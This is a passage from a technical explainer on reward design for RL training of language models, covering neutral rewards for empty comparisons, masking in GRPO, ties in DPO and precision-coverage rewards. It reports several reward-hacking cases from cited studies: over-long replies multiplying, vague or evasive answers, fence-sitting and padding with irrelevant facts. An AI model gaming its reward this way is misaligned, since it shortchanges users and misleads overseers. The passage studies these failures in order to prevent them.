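and the advantage of every scored pair shifts by −e·(c − μ). Both effects disappear only when c = μ.

The midpoint, c = 0.5, does little harm in the table, but it can favour empty pairs if the developer switches to a stricter judge. Suppose the new judge lowers every scored reward by 0.3. GRPO would cancel this shift if it applied to the whole group, but the empty pairs still get 0.5. The scored rewards are now 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the group's mean is 0.35. Before scaling, each empty pair gets +0.15 instead of −0.075, as much as the best scored pair. Training now favours the vague answers, even though neither the policy's answers nor c has changed. If the code fills in the scored mean or masks the empty pairs, the stricter judge doesn't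 change the advantages.

### Fill in the mean or mask the sample

Masking means leaving the empty pairs out of the group's mean and standard deviation and setting their advantages to zero. Assigning them the mean reward also makes their advantages zero, but the two extra rewards at the mean shrink the standard deviation from about 0.129 to 0.112. This makes the advantages of the six scored pairs about 15% larger.

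Filling multiplies the scored advantages by √(G/n), where G is the size of the group and n is the number of scored samples. In a group of eight, the factor is about 1.15 when six samples are scored and 2 when only two are. Groups with two scored samples are a problem under masking as well, because dividing by the standard deviation turns any two different rewards into +1 and −1, even if they are 0.61 and 0.60. In a group of eight, filling turns them into +2 and −2. A designer who keeps the division could skip groups with fewer than three or four scored samples. Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so it gives the same advantages with either method.

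Masking avoids the enlargement but leaves fewer samples to learn from. *CARE What Fails* (2025), which trains models to reason about images, corrects for this. It calculates advantages within a chosen subgroup and sets all other advantages to zero. It then multiplies the subgroup's advantages by √(K/K′), where K′ of K samples remain, so that small subgroups produce updates of a similar size. When six of eight samples remain, the factor is √(8/6), or 1.15, exactly the enlargement that filling produces. Masking and filling therefore push the policy in the same direction and differ only in step size.

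A more serious mistake is to set the empty pairs' advantages to zero but still include their placeholder rewards in the group's mean. If the placeholder is 0, five of the six scored pairs get a positive advantage. If it is 1, four of the six get a negative one.

### Masked samples can multiply

The closest published test of masking involves replies that are too long, not too empty. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training models on mathematics with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) per reply. A reply that hits the limit has no final answer, so it earns 0 even if its reasoning was sound. The researchers worried that this would teach the model the wrong lesson, and compared three rules on a model with 7 billion parameters:

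- keep the reward of 0;
- set the advantage of a cut-off reply to zero but keep its reward in the group's mean;
- leave cut-off replies out of both the mean and the update.

Under full masking, accuracy on the finished replies rose, as the researchers had hoped. But the share of cut-off replies rose steadily, and overall training accuracy fell. They call this "a form of reward hacking". The rule that kept the rewards in the mean gave results between those of full masking and no masking. When they tested the models with a limit of about 32,000 tokens, which few replies reach, all three were equally accurate, and the model trained without masking wrote shorter replies. They dropped masking from their final method.

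They don't explain in detail why cut-off replies multiplied. One plausible reason is that longer reasoning was more often correct, so the update favoured length, and nothing discouraged replies that exceeded the limit. A fairness reward that favours short answers could cause the opposite problem, because under masking there is no penalty for answers too short for the judge to compare.

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, had better results with masking. A model with 32 billion parameters improved from 30% to 36% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, when the researchers masked cut-off replies instead of punishing them. Their limit was 20,480 tokens, so they probably had fewer cut-off replies to mask. But they later added a penalty that grows as a reply nears the limit, and the score rose from 38% to 41%. Masking seems safest when the masked samples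 are rare and the policy has little control over their number.

A judge's errors fit that description better than a policy's vague answers do. *WebGrader* (2026) makes this distinction in a system that trains models to build websites. An automated grader tests each function of a site and returns pass, fail or inconclusive. Of 12,124 verdicts during training, 2,159 were inconclusive. In 1,784 of these, the site lacked the button or behaviour that the test needed, so they counted as failures in the reward. The other 375 were due to the grader's uncertainty and were excluded from the average.

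As a check, the researchers recalculated the rewards with those 375 counted as failures too. The ranking of at least one pair of sites changed in 19% of groups, but the top-ranked site or sites changed in only 3%. If they had instead masked all 2,159, a policy could have avoided a failing verdict by leaving the button out. For the swimmers, the same reasoning supports masking pairs labelled "failed" and closely monitoring how many pairs labelled "nothing to compare" the code masks.

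### When every pair in the group is empty

If all eight pairs are empty, they all get the same reward, so every advantage is zero whatever the value of c. A policy that has learned to give only vague answers therefore gets no signal to stop, even if the designer lowers c to 0 at that point.

The next table assumes that each pair is empty with the same probability, independently of the others. It uses the earlier numbers from the swimmers example for answers with five, two and one comparison axes, and adds a policy that is almost always vague. With a fixed c, a group provides no training signal when all eight pairs are empty. With a neutral reward, it also provides none when only one pair is scored, because there is no other scored pair to compare it with.

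| Chance that a pair is empty | All eight empty | At most one scored |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| 64% | 3% | 15% |
| 80% | 17% | 50% |
| 95% | 66% | 94% |

So a neutral reward loses its signal sooner than a fixed one, but a fixed reward gives a crude signal when nearly every sample in the group is empty. Che and colleagues show this for abstentions, which receive a reward of 0 in their set-up. If one reply in a group of G answers and the rest abstain, the answer's advantage is √(G − 1) if its reward is positive and −√(G − 1) if it is negative, whatever the size of the reward. A designer might set the penalty for a wrong answer at 4.5 points, so that answering has a positive expected reward only when the answer is more than 82% likely to be correct. Once answers are rare, dividing by the standard deviation makes the penalty act as if it were 1 point, and the threshold drops to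 50%.

The same formula applies when seven pairs are empty and one is scored. With c = 0.5, the scored pair gets an advantage of +2.65 whether it earns 0.51 or 0.90. With c = 0, it gets +2.65 for any positive reward, which would at least pull the policy back towards answers that a judge can compare.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that a policy which always gives the same answer can't leave that state when GRPO rewards agreement with the majority. *CIGPO* (2026) reports a real run that ended in a similar state. The model was learning to answer questions by reading several documents, and by training step 200 every output broke the required format and earned −2.0. Because every sample received the same penalty, all advantages were zero and the policy loss was 0.000, so the penalty no longer helped the model correct its format.

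Groups with identical rewards are common even in healthy runs. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines the advantage collapse rate as the share of groups in a batch in which every sample gets the same reward. The rate was between 28% and 45% in the paper's GRPO runs on mathematics. Across 245 training configurations, the rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final accuracy. Recording it takes very little extra computation, since GRPO already calculates each group's standard deviation. For a comparison reward, it would help to count all-empty groups separately from groups in which the judge gave eight identical scores.

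The usual penalty for drifting from the original model, called a KL penalty, still acts when every advantage is zero, so a developer might expect it to pull a collapsed policy back. Che and colleagues show that its pull can fade as well. In their model, if the policy answers with probability P, the pull on that decision is proportional to

P·(1 − P)·(v − v₀)

where v is the log-odds of answering now and v₀ the log-odds in the original model. Say the original model answers 99% of the time. When P has fallen to 50%, the product has a size of about 1.15. When P has fallen to 0.1%, the policy has drifted much further, but the product is only 0.011, a hundredth as large. The proof covers a simplified policy, not a full language model, but it is a reason not to rely on the KL penalty for a rescue. *DAPO* and the Skywork models had no KL penalty at all.

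Che and colleagues propose removing the option to abstain during training. The model always answers and states its confidence, and the reward depends on whether the answer is correct and how accurate the stated confidence is. After training, the developer's software withholds answers with low confidence. A designer of a comparison reward can't remove vagueness in the same way, because no single action makes an answer vague.

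### Drop the group, replace it or add a contrast

*DAPO* introduced dynamic sampling, the best-known way of handling groups with identical rewards. This method discards every group in which all the replies are right or all are wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. When the researchers added it as the last of their changes, the AIME score rose from 42% to 50%.

Later systems also drop groups with identical rewards. *Olmo 3* (2025) refills the batch using a more efficient version of the sampling. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) doesn't replace the dropped groups, and reports better performance in long runs than when they are kept in the loss calculation. According to the Skywork report, keeping these groups also gives any KL or entropy terms more weight than the developer intended, because the groups count towards those terms but add nothing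 to the policy's loss.

Refilling the batch takes a lot of extra computation, and the benefit varies. In *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains a model to rate image quality, all samples received the same reward in 15.75% of GRPO's groups. Dynamic sampling removed these groups and slightly improved the ratings, but it required 1.866 times as many samples and about 40% more training time, so the researchers went back to plain GRPO. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 70.6 with filtering and resampling and 71.2 without. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found no gain in accuracy.

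These experiments involve groups that are all right, all wrong or otherwise tied. For all-empty groups, a more basic objection to resampling is that it would discard the prompts on which the policy has already become vague. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out a similar problem with dynamic sampling, which discards the hardest prompts because a fixed number of attempts at a very hard problem will usually all fail. With a comparison reward, if the policy had become vague on the job prompts, the batch would fill up with swimming prompts. Every group in the batch would have a healthy spread of rewards, but the policy would never practise the prompts where it had stopped giving advice. In the theory of Che and colleagues, resampling doesn't prevent a collapse into abstention, and the collapse takes fewer training steps but about the same number of samples.

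*Reinforce-Ada* instead takes more samples on prompts that have given no signal so far. This would help if the policy still sometimes writes a substantial pair of answers. For a policy that is vague 80% of the time, the chance of at least two scored pairs rises from 50% with eight samples to 86% with sixteen.

Another option is to add virtual rewards to the group, as He et al. do. These rewards don't belong to any real reply and only change the group's mean and standard deviation. If all the real replies earned 0, the virtual rewards are slightly positive, so every real reply gets a negative advantage. If all the real replies earned the same positive reward, the virtual rewards are lower, so every real reply gets a positive advantage. This reduced the collapse rate to 11–18% and improved accuracy by 4–6 percentage points over GRPO.

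Adding virtual rewards to groups with identical rewards works as intended in mathematics, where a positive reward means a correct answer. With a neutral reward for empty lists, it would favour or penalise vague pairs when it should do neither. In a batch where just over half of the groups have identical rewards, an all-empty group of eight with c = 0.6 would get six virtual rewards below 0.6 under the published formulas, which gives every vague pair an advantage of +0.73. With c = 0, the advantage would be −0.73. A designer who combines the two methods has to keep virtual rewards away from empty groups or give those groups a reward of 0 first.

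*EmoGavel* (2026) adds a real output instead. When every reply in a group picks the wrong one of two options, the code appends the correct answer with a positive advantage, so the policy has a correct answer to learn from. In the swimmers example, a developer could keep one good pair of answers for each prompt, written by a person or saved from early in training, and append it to all-empty groups. There seems to be no published test of this for comparison rewards. The current policy would also rarely write the stored pair itself, and learning from such text can make training less stable.

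### PPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm than GRPO, does not need a group. It trains a second network, called a critic, to predict the reward that a reply will earn. If the only reward comes at the end and the code doesn't discount it, the simplest version of the advantage at each token is

A = R − V

where R is the reward for the whole reply and V is the critic's prediction at that point in the text. Using the critic's prediction for the prompt as the reward of an empty sample gives it an advantage of zero at the start. A good critic would predict about 0.9 for the swimming prompts and 0.3 for the job prompts, so the substitute would be neutral on both, without needing several samples of each.

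But the advantage moves away from zero if the critic's prediction changes later in the reply. Suppose the critic predicts 0.6 for the prompt and lowers its prediction to 0.5 once the answer turns vague. With R = 0.6, the remaining tokens get an advantage of +0.1, which slightly reinforces the vague continuation. Setting the advantage to zero at every token avoids this. The code should also leave the sample out of the critic's training, because otherwise the critic's training target would be its own prediction.

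PPO can still discourage vague answers when every sample is vague. If c = 0 and the critic still predicts 0.6, each vague answer gets an advantage of −0.6. This penalty lasts only until the critic learns to predict 0, and masking the vague samples removes it entirely.

### Preference training

Some developers skip the numerical reward and train on pairs of outputs in which a judge has marked one as better. The most common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the better output more likely relative to the worse one, compared with the original model. If the judge finds no difference between two outputs, the simplest neutral treatment is to drop the pair. Llama 3's developers dropped pairs of similar responses.

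Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested what happens when such pairs stay in the data. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence, took the two with the closest quality scores as a tied pair, and labelled the slightly better one as the winner. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO made the translations worse, and a similar experiment with summaries had the same result.

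They then replaced DPO's model of preferences with two older ones that allow for ties. Ordinary DPO assumes that the probability of winning is σ(d), where d measures how much training has increased the model's preference for one output over the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Rao and Kupper's 1967 model uses σ(d − α) instead, where α is the smallest difference that a judge can reliably notice. The probability left after counting both outputs' chances of winning goes to a tie. They set α so that two equally good outputs tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. With either of the older models, they could add tied pairs without the loss of quality.

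Modelling a tie pushes d towards zero, whereas dropping the pair has no effect. When d is zero, the model keeps its original odds of writing one output rather than the other. Models trained with ties did stay closer to the original model. That could slow a drift towards vague answers if the original model gave full ones, but it would also slow any improvement that the judge failed to notice. A developer who only has ordinary DPO could include each tied pair twice, once with each output as the winner, because the combined loss is also lowest when d is zero.

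### Half a point each

*MatrixReward* uses GRPO and gives each side half a point for a tie. Its judge compares every pair of replies in a group of eight on several dimensions, such as accuracy or tone. A reply's score on each dimension is its average over its seven comparisons.

Although half a point is a fixed midpoint, it stays neutral here as the policy improves, because the two replies in a comparison always share one point. The average score on any dimension is therefore exactly 0.5, however good or bad the replies are. The average of the swimmers' ratio, by contrast, can be anywhere from 0 to 1. But half a point is neutral only on average. If the judge did call a tie between a vague reply and a detailed one, a poor reply that would otherwise win 20% of its comparisons would score higher by being too vague to compare.

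If all eight replies tie on a dimension, that dimension does not affect which reply earns more. Masking the dimension and keeping the samples would have the same effect. If the replies tie on every dimension, each gets a quality reward of 0.5 and, assuming they all follow the required format, an advantage of zero. Like the common reward after a failed judgment, these equal rewards do not help a policy whose replies have all become vague.

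The published ablations support comparing replies directly, but none changes only the reward for a tie. Qwen3-8B trained with *MatrixReward* averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks of open-ended requests. The average was 57.86 when the judge scored each reply separately and the rest of the method stayed the same. It was 59.83 when a simple weighted average of the scores on each dimension replaced the more elaborate formula.

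### A second judge for tied groups

*ConRub-Med* compares answers in pairs to get a signal when all eight medical answers in a group earn exactly the same reward. The code splits them into four pairs and asks a judge twice which answer in each pair is better overall, reversing their order the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. Otherwise both get 0.

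In one example, two answers about a radiation dose met all seven criteria and earned the maximum reward, although one contained a dangerous error. The correct answer gave a dose of 2.14 millirem per hour. The other mistook a unit, multiplied the dose by 3,600 and arrived at 7,690. The judge picked the correct answer whichever answer came first.

Over the whole run, 847 of 15,456 groups had identical rewards, which produced 3,388 pairs. The judge called 2,923 of them the same, changed its verdict when the order was swapped in 314, and gave an invalid reply in 31. Only 120 pairs produced a preference, so 90 groups received a signal. When the researchers replaced Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.1 as the judge, the share of tied groups with a signal rose from 11% to 31%, so many of the ties were due to the judge's limits.

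The table shows the published ablation. The last column gives scores on a test of following precise instructions, such as a word limit. These scores also count towards the general average.

| Training | Medical average | General average | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.98 | 70.59 | 87.25 |
| Tied groups give no signal | 51.51 | 62.96 | 44.36 |
| Tied groups go to the second judge | 51.76 | 74.27 | 74.68 |
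| Same judge, preferences used in an added DPO loss | 43.02 | 69.68 | 77.45 |

The second judge barely changed the medical scores. Nearly all of the gain in the general average comes from IFEval, where training without the second judge had sharply lowered the score, to 44.36. It is unlikely that 90 groups, 0.6% of the total, prevented most of that drop. Three related runs with simpler criteria also had no second judge but scored between 80 and 83, so the low score may be due more to that particular set-up than to its handling of ties. Each version was trained only once, so chance could account for some of the difference.

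In the swimmers example, a second judge could score the eight pairs of answers in an all-empty group on the quality of their advice. If one pair gave a full plan and the others were vague, that pair would score higher. If all eight told both swimmers to ask an instructor, they would score the same and every advantage would still be zero.

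## Reward substance when a neutral reward is not enough

A neutral reward removes the advantage of being vague, but it doesn't reward being useful. A pair of full swimming plans and a pair of replies that only recommend a local instructor both receive q on average, so any other part of training that slightly favours short answers can determine which kind the policy learns to write.

To encourage content that answers the request, the designer needs a substance reward, which can be a separate reward or a factor in the existing one. In the swimming example, the designer could list five things that any beginner needs, such as breathing drills and a schedule for the first weeks, and ask a judge what share of them both answers cover.

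### Add or multiply

Suppose the policy samples four pairs of answers. In the table, fairness is *a*/*n* if the judge found differences and 1 if the answers really agree. The code assigns the vague pair the mean of the other three.

| Pair of answers | Fairness | Substance | Average of the two | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full plans, three of four differences acceptable | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
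| The same full plan for both | 1.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Short answers, one of two differences acceptable | 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| "Ask an instructor" for both | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.15 |

With fairness alone, the vague pair scores the group's mean, so its advantage is zero. Before scaling, averaging the fairness and substance scores lowers that advantage to −0.225, and multiplying them lowers it to −0.375.

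Multiplying rewards substance least on the prompts where the policy treats people worst. If the code fills in the mean for the same prompt, averaging gives a full pair 0.4 more reward than a vague one, whatever that mean is. Under multiplication, the gap is 0.8*q*. That is 0.72 on the swimming prompts, where *q* is 0.9, and 0.24 on the job prompts, where *q* is 0.3. GRPO evens out much of this difference between prompts when it divides by the standard deviation.

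Averaging has a different weakness because it lets content make up for unfairness. Two full plans in which the judge rejected every difference would earn 0.5, slightly more than the vague pair. Under multiplication, the full plans would earn 0. Which pair should score higher depends on whether detailed but unfair advice is worse than no advice, and for swimming lessons it probably isn't.

The empty-case reward still matters when substance is rewarded. Suppose three useful points are enough for full marks on substance, and an empty list of differences still earns 1. Using the earlier numbers (a 20% chance of a difference on each point, 60% of them acceptable), answers with ten points earn 0.64 on average and answers with three earn 0.80, so the policy gains by cutting its answers to three points. With a neutral reward for an empty list, both earn 0.60.

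The designer should also fill in a fairness score for vague pairs instead of masking them, because a masked pair's low substance score has no effect. Filling also lets the substance score rank the pairs in an all-empty group. If the two scores are multiplied, the shared fairness score must be above zero, or every reward in that group will be zero.

### Balance times helpfulness

Phan and colleagues use multiplication in their Political Consistency Training method, much as the image-editing reward multiplied execution by consistency. Half of their training prompts are open requests of the form "Tell me about [disputed topic]." A judge compares the policy's answer with two prewritten answers, one with a covert left-wing slant and one with a covert right-wing slant, and places it on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. The policy doesn't write the reference answers, so it can't remove their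 content.

A short, bland answer would still look balanced, so the same judge also gives a helpfulness score. The lowest score is for broken answers and for encyclopedia-style ones that list facts without evaluating anything. The middle score is for answers with real substance but an empty conclusion, such as "the debate continues". The top score requires specific evidence and a genuine conclusion, which may be a qualified one. Code converts both scores into points and multiplies them:

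| | Broken or encyclopedic (0) | Fence-sitting (1) | Substantive (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (4) | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Somewhat slanted (2) | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Strongly slanted (1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |

A balanced answer that evaluates nothing earns 0. If the code added the points instead, this answer would earn 4, as much as a substantive but strongly slanted answer.

In this table, a balanced fence-sitting answer still gets a higher reward (4) than a substantive but strongly slanted one (3). Suppose a policy's attempts at a substantive answer come out balanced with probability b and strongly slanted otherwise. Their average reward is 3 + 9b, which is more than 4 if b is above 1/9. Fence-sitting therefore gets a higher average reward only if the policy is very biased, with more than 8/9 of its substantive answers strongly slanted.

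The other half of the prompts ask for one side of an argument, such as how good or how bad a policy is. A second judge scores these answers only on helpfulness, from 0 to 5, and code converts the scores to rewards of −4, −2, −1, −0.5, 1 and 2. Moving from 3 to 4 raises the reward by 1.5, more than any other step above a score of 1. An answer made of confident generalities can't make that step, because a 4 requires specific evidence such as dates, statistics or court cases.

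Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 500 prompts of each kind, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge for training and GPT-5.5 as the judge for testing. Sentiment consistency, the balance score mentioned earlier, rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and helpfulness consistency rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. Gains on both measures were also large with three other judges, although sentiment consistency after training was only 45.2% with the strictest, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

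They argue that neither reward would work alone. A policy trained only for balance could hedge, refuse or present both sides of everything, since a judge would find no asymmetry in uniform caution. A policy trained only for helpfulness could adopt whatever slant each prompt suggests. This is plausible, but they publish no training run that uses only one of the rewards, or that uses the balance reward without its helpfulness factor. The results therefore show that the combination works, but they don't show how much each part contributes.

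Their scores for existing models give some indirect support. Of all the models they tested without this training, Claude 3 Opus had the highest sentiment consistency, 48.6%, and the lowest helpfulness consistency, 24.4%. Caution seems to be one way to look balanced, but it isn't the only way. Grok 4.1 Fast had nearly the same sentiment consistency, 47.4%, and scored 87.6% for helpfulness.

### Precision and coverage

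If the designer has a list of what a good answer should contain, the substance reward can be coverage, the share of that list that the answer includes. The fault-finding part of the reward is then precision, the share of the answer's own content that is correct. Several reward designs combine precision P and coverage R in their harmonic mean, called F1:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A blank answer has no content, so its precision is zero divided by zero. But its coverage is 0, so F1 is 0 if the code sets precision to any positive number. If the code sets precision to "not a number", F1 is also "not a number". The designer no longer has to choose a reward for blank answers, unless the list of desired content is also empty.

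Ryu and colleagues built a reward of this type, called FORK, after finding that rewarding coverage alone led to padding. A grader model splits each answer into pieces of about a sentence. Each point on the list is worth one credit, divided equally among the pieces that address it, so if three pieces all advise seeing a doctor, each gets a third of a credit. A piece with too little credit counts as unnecessary, and precision is the share of pieces that are both necessary and correct.

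Suppose an answer has ten sentences, all necessary and correct, and covers 80% of the list. Its F1 is 0.89. Adding five sentences of filler lowers precision to 0.67 and F1 to 0.73, whereas a reward for coverage alone would stay at 0.80.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. The table gives percentages, except for length:

| Training reward | Coverage | Precision | Preferred to original model | Average length |
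|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.6 | 46.6 | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1 | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3 | 8,457 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 3,533 |

The 10.6% quoted earlier for the coverage reward comes from the paper's abstract and is for a stronger variant that adds new criteria during training. The ordinary coverage reward did worse, at 3.1%.

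For the third row, the researchers added two items to each list, one requiring every part of the answer to be necessary and one requiring every claim to be correct. This barely helped, probably because two items carry little weight in a long list. Adding "the answers should be substantive" as one more item on a fairness judge's checklist might help just as little.

When the reward was a simple average of precision and coverage, coverage reached only 26.2%, against 32.5% with F1, while precision was slightly higher, at 55.3%. This is because an average always gives a point of precision the same weight as a point of coverage, so the policy can improve whichever is easier. Under F1, a point of coverage is worth (P/R)² times as much as a point of precision, where P is precision and R is coverage. At the original model's scores, that is about four times as much, so F1 strongly favours improving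 coverage.

In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) used F1 as the reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4o extracted the claims from each conversation once, before training. Coverage was the share of these claims that the note contained, and precision was the share of the note's claims that the conversation supported. A blank note contains none of the claims, so its reward is 0.

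Precision rose from 84.4% to 89.9% and coverage from 64.6% to 69.2%. The policy therefore didn't become more accurate by leaving things out. No run used precision alone, so it's unclear whether the policy would have done so without the coverage term.

Jhaveri and colleagues also tested a version that gave no reward to any note with an F1 below 0.6. It reached about the same scores in two passes through the data instead of three. The original model already averaged 0.73, so most notes probably met this threshold. On a harder task, all three notes in a group might fall below it and earn 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the differences between them.

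### A support agent that could avoid the question

A reference list can also be wrong about what the policy should cover. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B to answer customers' questions about a bank's referral programme, using old replies by human staff as reference answers. About a quarter of the factual claims in those replies were not fully supported by the records the model could look up, so the researchers counted only supported claims towards coverage.

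They compared precision, coverage and F1 as rewards. A reply counts as flagged if a judge found an unsupported claim, a distortion or a broken rule in it. All figures are percentages:

| Training reward | Text answers flagged | Met the customer's need | Answered in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 89.0 | 72.3 |
| Precision | 24.8 | 61.8 | 77.6 |
| Coverage | 76.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 |
| F1 | 32.5 | 68.3 | 81.2 |

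Rewarding precision alone produced the fewest flagged answers, but the model met the customer's need least often. The researchers attributed this to evasion, since a short reply that leaves parts of the question unanswered contains few claims that could be unsupported. Rewarding coverage alone had the opposite effect, because nothing discouraged the model from adding claims it could not support.

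This system also had an explicit reward for empty content. A reply that made no factual claims, such as one that only asked the customer a question, had its precision capped at 0.6. The rule about the sign of c − q applies here too. If precision is the only reward, a policy whose factual replies average below 0.6 does better with a reply that contains no facts and gets the full 0.6.

The final version replaced F1 with

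P × (0.3 + 0.7R)

where R also takes account of whether the reply meets the customer's need. The two formulas differ most when a reply is accurate but doesn't overlap with the old one:

| Precision | Coverage | F1 | P × (0.3 + 0.7R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

An accurate reply keeps 30% of the reward even if it contains none of the supported claims. This is sensible when the reference is unreliable, but it also partly rewards accurate replies that miss the point. A reply with no factual claims and zero coverage would get at most 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 from this formula.

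When Stoianov and colleagues made this change and kept the rest of the reward the same, the share of flagged answers fell from 17.2% to 12.3%, while the share of answers that met the customer's need barely changed, from 59.1% to 60.5%. They then replaced a general penalty for breaking rules with ten specific checks and a separate penalty for missing the customer's need. The share of answers that met the need rose by another 10 points, and the share of flagged answers fell to 8.1%. Because they made these two changes together, the results don't show which mattered more.

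Even the final model met the customer's need only 71.5% of the time, compared with 89.0% for the untrained model, so the added rewards for content didn't fully reverse the drop caused by training for accuracy. This isn't an argument against training, because the untrained model's replies were far less reliable.

The agent could also avoid answering by passing the conversation to a human. A transfer received no reward unless simple checks suggested that it was appropriate, for example because the customer had asked for a person. Even an appropriate transfer received less if another reply in the same GRPO group had answered in text and scored higher. A designer could treat vague answers to the swimmers in the same way, lowering their reward only if another pair in the group gave useful advice, since that would show that the policy could do better.

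### True facts about the wrong subject

It seems obvious that a reward for precision alone should make answers less detailed. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen and colleagues describe exactly this failure, but their published comparison of rewards shows something else. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer factual questions with up to three rewards:

- precision, F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T the total number of claims;
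- detail, λ·log(1 + F);
- relevance, which adds μ if a judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model.

The table gives averages over six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Rewards | λ | μ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
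| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With precision as the only reward, the number of supported claims rose from 23.5 to 30.0. The total fell from about 46 to 40, but only because the model dropped more than half of its unsupported claims.

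The 1 in the denominator may be part of the explanation. The researchers added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also slightly rewards substance. A blank answer earns 0, one supported claim earns 0.50, ten earn 0.91 and fifty earn 0.98. The 1 can't explain everything, because adding claims to an answer that already has forty barely changes the reward. A policy that gets 70% of its claims right earns about 0.64 with ten claims and 0.68 with forty.

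Copying this formula for the swimmers would be a mistake. A reward of a/(n + 1) would also give 0 to an empty list, but it would reward each acceptable difference, such as recommending towels of different colours. Acceptable differences between two answers often have no value to the reader, whereas a supported fact usually has some.

Answers became less relevant when only precision was rewarded. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers only 43.5% of the time, and adding the reward for detail lowered this to 36.9%, even though precision and detail both improved. The model had learned to add true but general statements. In an early experiment, it answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by identifying him as an immigration attorney and then listing many correct facts about immigration law.

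The relevance reward fixed most of this. With rewards for precision and relevance, the answers were more accurate than the original model's and more often preferred. Adding a small reward for detail produced about four more supported claims with little downside. But when the researchers raised the weight of the detail reward from 0.01 to 0.1, the problem came back and the preference rate fell to 45.7%.

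This is probably because, at the higher weight, padding an answer with true facts raises the reward almost as much as answering the question better. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the number of supported claims from 30 to 60 adds 0.007 to the reward at the lower weight and 0.07 at the higher one, while winning the relevance comparison adds 0.1.

In the swimming example, this is a reason to count only content that helps a beginner, rather than counting facts or words. Otherwise, two answers could both earn a high score for detail by giving a history of the front crawl.

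### Comparisons that are never empty

Another approach is to change what the judge compares, so that vague outputs get a definite, low score. *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) trained models to describe their own behaviour accurately. In one experiment, a model had learned to imitate coins with different biases and then had to state each coin's bias. The reward was the log-likelihood of the model's own simulated flips, given the bias it stated.

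The non-committal statement here is that a coin is fair. If the simulated coin lands heads 90% of the time, stating 0.9 gets an average reward of −0.33 per flip and stating 0.5 gets −0.69. Non-committal statements need no special case, because every statement implies a prediction and a vague one gives a poor one. On coins held out of this training, R² between stated and simulated biases rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

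Their second experiment is closer to the swimmers' problem. The model stated a rule for how it handles a type of request, such as one that encourages discrimination, and separately responded to a request of that type. The reward was higher if the response followed the rule. The model writes both the rule and the response, and a rule such as "I respond responsibly" would be hard to break.

Pres and colleagues limit this in two ways. They prompt the model to name what it will refuse, what it will provide and under what conditions, which makes an empty rule harder to write. They also average the verdicts of several judges with opposed ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and deontology, to test whether a rule constrains how people with different moral views would interpret it.

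A specific rule should lead all the judges to the same verdict, whereas with a vague one each judge applies its own ethics. If three of five judges decide that a response follows a vague rule, the reward is 0.6, compared with 1 for a specific rule that the response clearly follows and 0 for one that it clearly breaks. The vague rule therefore still earns more on average if the model's specific rules would be right less than 60% of the time. The jury also does little to discourage vague rules when the response is so harmless that every judge approves of it.

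In practice, the rules did become informative. A separate model that used them to predict whether the trained model would refuse a request improved from 36% to 92%, which would have been unlikely with vague rules. Pres and colleagues also trained the responses without training the rules, so the trained model earned nothing by making a rule vaguer. With this training, the share of harmful requests in a standard test that got past the model fell from 15.0% to 0.5%, without a substantial rise in refusals of harmless requests.

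A designer can also avoid lists of differences altogether. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) used pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and an ordinary reward model, which gives any answer a numerical quality score. Their method, reward symmetrization, uses code to score each answer under its own prompt, swap the demographic words, score it again under the other prompt and average the two scores.

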